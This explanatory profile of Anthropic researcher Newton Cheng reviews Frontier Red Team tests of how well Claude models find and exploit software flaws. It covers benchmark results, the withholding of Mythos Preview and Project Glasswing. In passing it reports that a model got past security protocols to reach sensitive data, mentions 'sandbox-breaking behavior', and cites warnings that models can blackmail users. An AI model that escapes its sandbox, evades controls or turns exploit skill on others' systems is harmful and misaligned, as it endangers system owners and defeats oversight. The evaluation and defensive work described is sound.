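# Newton Cheng on frontier red teaming and AI cyber capabilities

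## Newton Cheng's work and public statements

Newton Cheng is a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He leads the cyber misuse team within the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and studies defences against them. Cheng's team tries to find out how much a model could help someone break into other people's computers, preferably before Anthropic releases the model.

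Cheng's name appeared outside specialist circles mainly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. He spoke to the press about that decision and co-wrote several of the technical posts supporting it. Those posts make up most of his public record, and he has made few public statements of his own.

The MATS mentor profile *Newton Cheng* gives his title as "Cyber Lead" of the Frontier Red Team. MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. The short profile includes no dates, earlier jobs or education. It lists his interests as threat modelling for cyber risks, more sophisticated and realistic tests of hacking ability, and the science of evaluating what language models can do. All three appear in work that carries his name.

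Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they want, and which step of the attack currently holds them back. A model that removes that step can turn many would-be attackers into real ones, while one that only speeds up an easy step changes little. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a post that Cheng co-signed. They note that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, but they chose to study how attack code is written because a shortage of expertise has historically limited that step the most.

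In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people. Many of these use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Anthropic reported that Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. These contests are easy to score, but they are less realistic than actual attacks because someone planted the flaws for contestants to find, and widely used software is larger and better defended.

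The "science" part concerns whether a score means anything. If every strong model passes a test, the test cannot rank them or show how far the best one can go. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark for attack code was hard enough for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had the model look for new flaws in real programs and attack those. This demonstrated what the model could do but did not measure it well.

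### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do what its owner does not want. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or data. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and much of what Cheng has signed is about how much of that work an AI model can now do.

A malicious web page might contain a script that makes the browser mishandle its memory and crash. A script that does this on demand is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but all the attacker gains is a crashed tab. To go further, the attacker has to turn the memory error into exploit primitives, which are reliable abilities such as reading or overwriting memory at a chosen address, and then combine them until the browser runs the attacker's own code.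 Browser makers add defenses against this. V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, keeps a page's objects in an isolated region of memory called a sandbox, so a flaw inside the sandbox does not by itself give access to the rest of the browser. An attacker may therefore need to chain several steps, sometimes using several vulnerabilities, and the attempt fails if any step does.

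A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. No fix exists, so users can do little about it directly. An N-day is a vulnerability that has been publicly disclosed but remains unpatched on some devices. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given device. During that time, the fix can help attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, a practice known as patch diffing, to see what changed and work backwards to the bug.

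This used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues recount that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. Defenders have built their update schedules around such delays.

The distinction also matters for policy. A model good at finding zero-days can help defenders as well as attackers, because whoever finds the flaw first can report it. Skill at exploiting N-days favors attackers more, because the maintainers have already written the fix and the defender's remaining task is to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw.

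### From test results to release decisions

In security, a red team plays the attacker against its own side, and "frontier" refers to the most capable current AI models. Anthropic describes the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences, and its researchers try to present technical findings in a form that officials and companies can act on. The team's remit covers hacking, biological risks and systems that act autonomously, including robots. The team is small for that remit, with 15 people around the time of the Mythos Preview announcement, according to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*

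Mythos Preview is the clearest case of the team's findings influencing a release decision. In internal testing, the model could find complex vulnerabilities, but its ability to turn them into primitives and combine those into complete attacks worried the testers most. Cheng and colleagues call this ability one of the primary reasons for the restricted rollout. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems.

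The findings also shaped Anthropic's safeguards. In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that wider release of models this capable would depend on better ways to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model. Blocking also hinders legitimate security work, because a request to write an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from an engineer testing an employer's network. To address this, Anthropic introduced a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for less restricted access.

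The company then eased its restrictions on access in stages. In June it extended the partnership to about 150 new organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It later developed a separate line of models, Claude Fable, to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October it split the verification programme into three access tiers and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them.

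None of this gives the red team a veto. According to Futurism's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the company's executives decided to limit Mythos Preview. Anthropic made a similar decision in late November 2026, when it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer if progress by January falls short.

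The team often tests models with their safeguards switched off, as Xiao and colleagues did when they measured Anthropic's public models. This is the right way to learn what a model is capable of, or what a thief who stole it would have. It does not measure how much an ordinary customer could extract from the same model with the safeguards on, and a release decision depends on that too.

### The VentureBeat interview

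Cheng's only known press interview was with VentureBeat, a technology news site, when Mythos Preview was announced. One sentence from it circulated widely: "The fallout–for economies, public safety, and national security–could be severe." Mark Sullivan quotes it in Fast Company Middle East's *Did Anthropic just soft-launch the scariest AI model yet?* and describes Cheng as blunt about the risks of future models. Sullivan dwells on the word "fallout", which suggested to him a kind of cyberattack he would rather not think about.

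Cheng's sentence also appears word for word in Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. The published texts do not show whether he drafted it himself or repeated language that colleagues had agreed on. Either way, it is Anthropic's official position, which Cheng endorsed, and his wording is weak evidence of what he would say unprompted.

In the announcement, the sentence ends a short argument that also explains why Anthropic is holding the model back. Anthropic says AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Given the rate of progress, it argues, others will soon have the same capabilities, and some of them may not be committed to using them safely. The fallout from that could be severe, so Anthropic wants defenders to get a head start. The warning is therefore more about these capabilities spreading than about approved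 partners using Mythos Preview. It is also rather loose, because Anthropic mentions hospitals, power grids and banks, and puts the current cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year, but doesn't say how likely the severe outcome is or estimate how much worse things would get.

The April announcement said only that the spread would not take long. On 22 May, Cheng and four co-authors wrote that they expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. This is the closest Cheng has come to making a forecast.

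The April warning has held up well and was, if anything, cautious. That same month, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. By early December, Anthropic had developed the Fable models for broader release, and another developer had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Anthropic likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview for its strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. GLM-5.3 may not equal Mythos Preview, and one model without safeguards does not make such abilities widely available. But by the early end of the predicted range, they had begun to spread beyond the developers who restrict them, as the warning described.

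Web and news searches turn up no talk, panel, podcast or later interview by Cheng.

### Joint posts and colleagues' statements

Cheng has said little in his own name. The posts he signed are fair evidence of positions he was willing to put his name to, but it is hard to tell from them which claims were his idea or how strongly he holds each one, and the author lists only sometimes help. What others at Anthropic have told reporters may not reflect his views.

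In March 2026, Cheng was listed fourth of five authors on *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues), which analyzed an attack that an earlier Claude model had written against the Firefox browser. A month later he was listed second on the main assessment of the new model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its seven lead names are in alphabetical order, followed by nineteen more, also in alphabetical order, so being listed second doesn't show that he led the work. The June post on N-days lists Winnie Xiao first and the other seven authors alphabetically. Cheng is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on the May post on exploit development, which by the usual convention marks him as its main author and makes that post the best candidate for a single text to represent his thinking.

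Cheng and colleagues expect writing exploits to require far less specialist expertise as models of this class spread. They argue that misjudging a model's abilities has more serious consequences as models improve. They want more public benchmarks that are hard, built by experts in the field, and cover more stages of an attack. They add that better measurement is necessary but not sufficient for responsible deployment.

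Several colleagues have been more outspoken. In July 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, called for safety standards across the AI industry, warning that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Nicholas Carlini, a co-author on all four posts, told Bloomberg that Mythos had quickly got past security protocols and reached sensitive data. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter featured Keane Lucas, another frequent co-author, when it previewed Claude's record in student hacking contests ahead of a presentation at the DEF CON hacker conference.

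A forecast by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is the easiest statement to misattribute. In June 2026 he predicted that advanced hacking abilities would reach open-weight models in seven to ten months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). Anybody can download and run open-weight models, so their developers cannot enforce safeguards after release. Clinton's range overlaps with the one in the May post, but it starts about two months later, in late January 2027, and concerns a narrower class of model.

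Graham's call for common standards can't be attributed to Cheng either. The May and June posts recommend harder benchmarks, faster patching and a move to programming languages that prevent many memory errors. Neither post proposes new laws or binding industry-wide rules.

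## Controlled tests of how well AI models write exploits

In March 2025 Anthropic put Claude's hacking skill at about the level of an undergraduate, up from that of a high-school student a year earlier. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) based this on capture-the-flag challenges. On Intercode, a public set for high-school competitions, in under a year Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the problems to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year before. The team also wrote new challenges to make sure Claude had not seen the answers in training.

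That model still lacked two skills that real attackers need. It struggled to find flaws in compiled programs without the source code, and it could not move through a simulated network of about 50 machines unaided. With a toolkit called Incalmo, it could follow simple instructions to carry out an attack much like a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security.

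Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (August 2025) covers seven contests. Claude solved easy problems very quickly but got stuck on hard ones, so its placings depended heavily on the difficulty of the contest. In PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, it solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished in the top 3%. In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, though about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

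### Saturated tests

By April 2026, the older tests had little left to measure. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, so Cybench can't rank the two models. Scores just below 100% are also hard to compare, because the last few problems may be faulty or odd, and a gap of two or three points may not reflect a difference in ability.

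Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview performed equally well on Cybench, but on ExploitGym, one of the harder tests released in May, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the new tests revealed a gap that older, nearly saturated tests had hidden.

### The May 2026 study

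The new tests give the model a known bug and measure how far it can get towards a working exploit. Epoch AI treats this as a separate ability from finding bugs. The results support that, since many models can trigger a bug but make no further progress towards an exploit.

Cheng and colleagues mainly used two new academic benchmarks for their tests. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, created one of them, ExploitBench. It uses 41 now-fixed bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the bug, so it does not have to find the bug itself.

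Lee and Brumley divided exploit writing into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. The lowest tiers cover reaching and triggering the bug. The tiers above them cover control over memory inside V8's sandbox, then control outside it, and finally arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. A model that escapes the sandbox but gets no further still gets credit for the escape. Software does all the scoring, without a human or AI judge. At the lower tiers, it runs the model's code on the vulnerable and fixed versions and compares the results. At the higher tiers, it repeats the attack with memory laid out differently each time, so the model can't rely on a memorised address.

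Each attempt was limited to 300 turns. Models got three attempts per bug without automatic prompts and three more with them. These prompts warned models when they were running out of turns or urged them to continue if they stopped early. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

Every model could trigger the bugs, but only those from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress towards controlling memory inside the sandbox. Only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the sandbox, doing so for more than half of the bugs. It reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model did so in the shared set-up, though one did on 2 bugs with proprietary scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions.

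The figure of 21 counts any bug that Mythos Preview fully exploited at least once in six attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. A full exploit gives an attacker control of V8, which amounts to control of only about one browser tab. The attacker would need further steps to take over the computer.

One of the exploits particularly impressed Lee. The publicly known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Reliability matters a lot to an attacker, who may get only one try before the target notices. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

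ExploitGym is a broader test, built from 898 fixed bugs in V8, the Linux kernel and a range of open-source projects. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built it with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model gets the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to break into a running copy of the program and retrieve a hidden string. A second AI model then judges whether the first model used the intended bug, and there is no partial credit. In the standard version, the researchers switch off security defences such as the V8 sandbox.

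Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended bug on 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17%, and Opus 4.6 on 15, or under 2%. When success by any route counts, Mythos Preview captured 226 strings and Opus 4.6 captured 36. These higher counts are closer to practical ability, since an attacker would not care which bug worked, but the intended-bug counts are a cleaner measure of skill with a given bug. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor across all three kinds of target, and it was one of only two models in the published results that could often exploit the Linux kernel.

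### A doubling time measured in weeks

The third benchmark in the May study, SCONE-bench, uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and steal as much as it can in a simulation, and its score is the total stolen, in dollars. Anthropic developed the test with MATS and its own fellowship programme. The 2026 version contains 12 contracts whose flaws became known after the models' training data ended, and each model had eight tries per contract.

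Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only one to break all 12 contracts. Cheng and colleagues plotted total revenue against release date for Anthropic's models. Revenue doubled every 1.1 months on average up to Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months, or about three weeks, since then.

That is the most striking growth rate in Cheng's published work, and probably the least suitable to generalise from. There are only 12 contracts, and their values differ widely, so a model that breaks one more valuable contract can gain millions of dollars without being much more skilled. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to the contracts that other models failed to break. The trend also can't last long, because doubling every 0.7 months would multiply the total more than 100,000 times in a year, far beyond what the contracts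 hold. The team had predicted an eventual plateau and wrote in May that it had not yet arrived, but a model that has already broken all 12 contracts can improve its score only by draining more money from them.

### The June 2026 study of N-days

The June study centers on the patch because a real attacker would have it too, whereas ExploitBench supplies the patch as a convenience. A security fix usually changes a few lines in a very large program. If the new lines reject inputs above a certain size, for example, the old version accepted them, so the attacker knows where the mistake is and roughly what triggers it.

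Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. To see how much AI could shorten that time, they tested Claude models on 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

For Firefox, each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and a limit of three million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Six models had three tries at each of 18 patches. The first task was to produce a crash on demand, which the grader counted only if the old version crashed and the new one did not. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 patches, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14.

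Next, the model had to turn its crash into an exploit that read a secret file from outside the JavaScript sandbox. Mythos Preview succeeded 8 times, Opus 4.8 twice, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 once each, and the other two models never. Mythos Preview was also much more consistent. When the researchers repeated the crash test 50 times per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each.

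The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. They got the old and new binaries, Microsoft's public advisory, and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Each model again had three tries, as a user with few privileges on a test machine. A crash counted as partial success, and full success meant gaining SYSTEM privileges, which give complete control of the machine. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced crashes for 13 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.8 for 15 and Mythos Preview for 18. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, with eight different exploits. Opus 4.8 came close several times but could not combine the parts into a working exploit.

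The main results from Cheng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues show where the models differ most:

| Test | What counts as success | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 bugs) | Arbitrary code execution | 21 | 0 (all others, shared set-up) |
| ExploitGym (898 bugs) | Break-in through the intended bug | 157 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| Firefox (18 patches) | Crash | 14 | 11 (Opus 4.8) |
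| Firefox (18 patches) | Working exploit | 8 | 2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Windows kernel (21 patches) | Crash | 18 | 15 (Opus 4.8) |
| Windows kernel (21 patches) | Full control | 8 | 0 (Opus 4.8) |

Opus 4.8 is almost as good as Mythos Preview at causing crashes. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's advantage is in what it does after a crash, so a test that measured only crashes would have missed most of it.

### From patch to exploit in an afternoon

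The researchers took about two hours to prepare the files for all 21 cases. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest of the eight Windows exploits then took about 5.7 hours. At that pace, an attacker who started when Microsoft published a Windows kernel fix at 10 a.m. would have a working exploit before 6 p.m. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each.

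Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fairly quick. If a computer's owner puts off the restart until then, the computer is exposed to a finished exploit for more than ten days. Many organisations are slower because, as Axios notes, they often have to test a patch for side effects and schedule downtime to install it. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window.

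Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, with a median wait of 19 days for the patches in the study. Mythos Preview had its first working exploit in just under an hour. Even users who install updates promptly cannot get a fix until Mozilla ships it.

The times in this example are the fastest of three runs, and Mythos Preview got no full exploit from 13 of the 21 Windows patches. All 21 bugs help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an outsider would first need another way in. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. They measured the speed and the price, but the claim about expertise is an inference, because security specialists built the test environment and no novice took part.

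Their finding about Microsoft's warnings is better supported. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of these, and gained full control through one Microsoft had rated unlikely. An administrator who uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait is relying on a scale based on what human attackers can do.

### Fixed conditions and defended networks

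Both studies compare models well. When several models get the same bugs, tools and budget, a result of 21 to 0 is very hard to attribute to luck. ExploitGym's comparison is slightly looser because each model runs in the software its developer recommends, so the score reflects both the model and the software.

The number of successes is much less informative about what would happen in an actual attack. The tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. The models started from a known bug, ExploitGym's standard version left out defences that real systems have, and the Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Nobody was trying to detect or remove intruders. The tests were harder in other ways, because a determined attacker can use more than two hours or three million tokens and can try again another day. The scores are therefore neither an upper nor a lower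 limit on real-world success. Neither study tested the other stages of an attack on a defended network, such as moving from one machine to the next. The multi-step simulations in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), come closer to such an attack.

### Progress since Mythos Preview

Exploit-writing scores jumped with Mythos Preview, and those published since have risen more gradually. Epoch AI judged the jump real and large, and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its successor, Mythos 5, described exploit-writing scores far above Opus 4.8's but only modestly above Mythos Preview's. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 74.2%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, by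 the security company Penligent. These percentages presumably include partial credit, since Mythos Preview fully exploited only about half of the bugs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% in the same comparison, about the same as Mythos Preview, and Penligent describes it as broadly available. Anthropic launched a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, 18 days after Cheng and his co-authors predicted wide availability in six to twelve months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Whether the forecast came true early depends on whether a model with its most dangerous abilities blocked counts as available.

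In September, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Its scores therefore also indicate what Fable 5.2 could do if someone got past the safeguards.

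The main cyber score for Mythos 5.2 measures finding bugs, not exploiting them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. The share found rose by about 10% in relative terms, but the number missed fell by more than 40%, from roughly 340 to 190. Only about a tenth of the bugs are left to find, so this test, too, is running out of room to measure improvement.

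## Bug-hunting in real software and the case for arming defenders

The exploit benchmarks use flaws that someone has already found. To test whether a model can find new ones, the Frontier Red Team had it search current software for flaws it could not have memorised. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Cheng is fourth of the seven authors, after three who contributed equally.

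The researchers put the model in a simulated computer with the latest versions of the projects. They gave it debuggers, which let a programmer inspect a program as it runs, and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. They gave it no instructions for using these tools and no software built specially for finding bugs.

They concentrated on memory errors because a crash is easy to confirm. Many crashes are harmless, though, so Claude reviewed its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked what was left. Anthropic's security researchers then checked each bug in the first batch and wrote the fixes by hand. Outside researchers joined them as the number of bugs grew.

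The model first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that handles PDF files, and reading through its code, but found nothing useful. It then went through the record of past changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for similar code that hadn't been fixed. Fuzzers don't reason about code this way, which helps explain how some flaws survived for decades in heavily fuzzed projects.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), again with Cheng as fourth author, describes a two-week search of Firefox in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The model found its first vulnerability in twenty minutes. While Anthropic's staff were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more crashes, and Mozilla encouraged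 the staff to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one. They eventually sent 112 reports.

The researchers also asked Opus 4.6 to exploit these bugs, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the model was better at finding and fixing bugs than at exploiting them, which "gives defenders the advantage", but they doubted the gap would last very long. It lasted about a month, until Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment for their April assessment of Mythos Preview and the new model wrote 181 working exploits, though against a test version of Firefox that lacked the browser's sandbox.

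### The April assessment of Mythos Preview

For the April work, the researchers placed each program in a sealed environment without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would score 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might score 5. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important enough to pursue.

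The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers. The flaw was in the code that tracks which parts of a network transmission have arrived. Two small mistakes, each normally harmless, together let an outsider crash the machine remotely. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. That total is a fairer price for the flaw than the under $50 spent on the successful run, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

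The OpenBSD flaw shows how thorough the model is, but an attacker can use it only to crash a machine, and the team found nothing more serious in that system. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. In Linux, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger after several thousand scans, but layered defences stopped it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. It could take over a Linux machine only if it already had an account there.

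Professional security contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. In a sample of 198 reports, the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

The model did less well in later samples. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that it rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that they confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.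 Most of the bugs are real, but the model's own ratings probably overstate the number of severe ones by at least 50%.

When the April assessment came out, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues therefore withheld most details and published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the withheld documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash. A match proves that the document existed in April but not that its contents are correct, so at first readers had to take most of the claims on trust.

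### The argument for giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's unsigned *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) made an earlier version of the case for defenders, urging security teams to start using AI because attackers already were. The company had assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. It avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as work on advanced exploitation or malware. At that point it still seemed possible to favour defenders by choosing what to train the model to do.

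Mythos Preview made that look much less promising. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train it to exploit software. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer can't easily build a model that is excellent at fixing bugs but poor at exploiting them, though it can still control who gets the model and when.

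Anthropic expects comparable models to spread, as it warned in April, so early access would give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same help. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, partly because they can check new code before releasing it. They accept that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release these models carelessly.

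The spread has already begun with GLM-5.3, but the long-run claim is much harder to assess. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also turn them into attacks. Checking new code also does not protect old equipment that no longer receives updates. Carlini and colleagues give no date for when defenders will gain the advantage, so a bad year or two for defenders would not refute the claim.

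Cheng signed the April version of this argument and the February and March posts urging defenders to act quickly. The October 2025 post and the announcements about Project Glasswing carry only the company's name.

The April paper also recommended that organisations without access to Mythos Preview run public models over their own code, which it said could uncover hundreds of flaws in projects that had never tried it. It also called for faster updates, automatic where possible, and plans for critical software that nobody supports any more. Defences that discourage people by making an attack tedious may need rethinking, because a model will work through the extra steps quickly and cheaply.

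### Withholding the model and launching Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to everyone, which would have given attackers and defenders equal access, and the model's ability to write exploits was a main reason. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for a working remote attack in the evening and had one by morning. This anecdote about engineers at an AI company doesn't establish what ordinary novices could do, but it shows why a general release worried the team. In May the company said that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

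Anthropic therefore launched Project Glasswing with partners that included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $2.5 million to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

After a month, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier. Mozilla's number is the most informative because it counts fixes.

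The June expansion added organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also due to join.

In August, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos 5 to help many more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do that. The company began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product for businesses, and started working with security companies to build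 the model into their tools. It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Claude Security describes each flaw in detail, which would also help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, so much of the remaining risk depends on how well it enforces that rule.

### Can maintainers keep up?

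Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects and counted 629 patches. The patched share doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

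The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the May figures. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he wrote that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company had offered three explanations for the low number:

- Many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix.
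- Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the count was probably too low.
- Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first explanation no longer covers the early reports. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may have been fixed without being counted. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so they are not simply ignoring them. The most plausible main cause is that they are overloaded.

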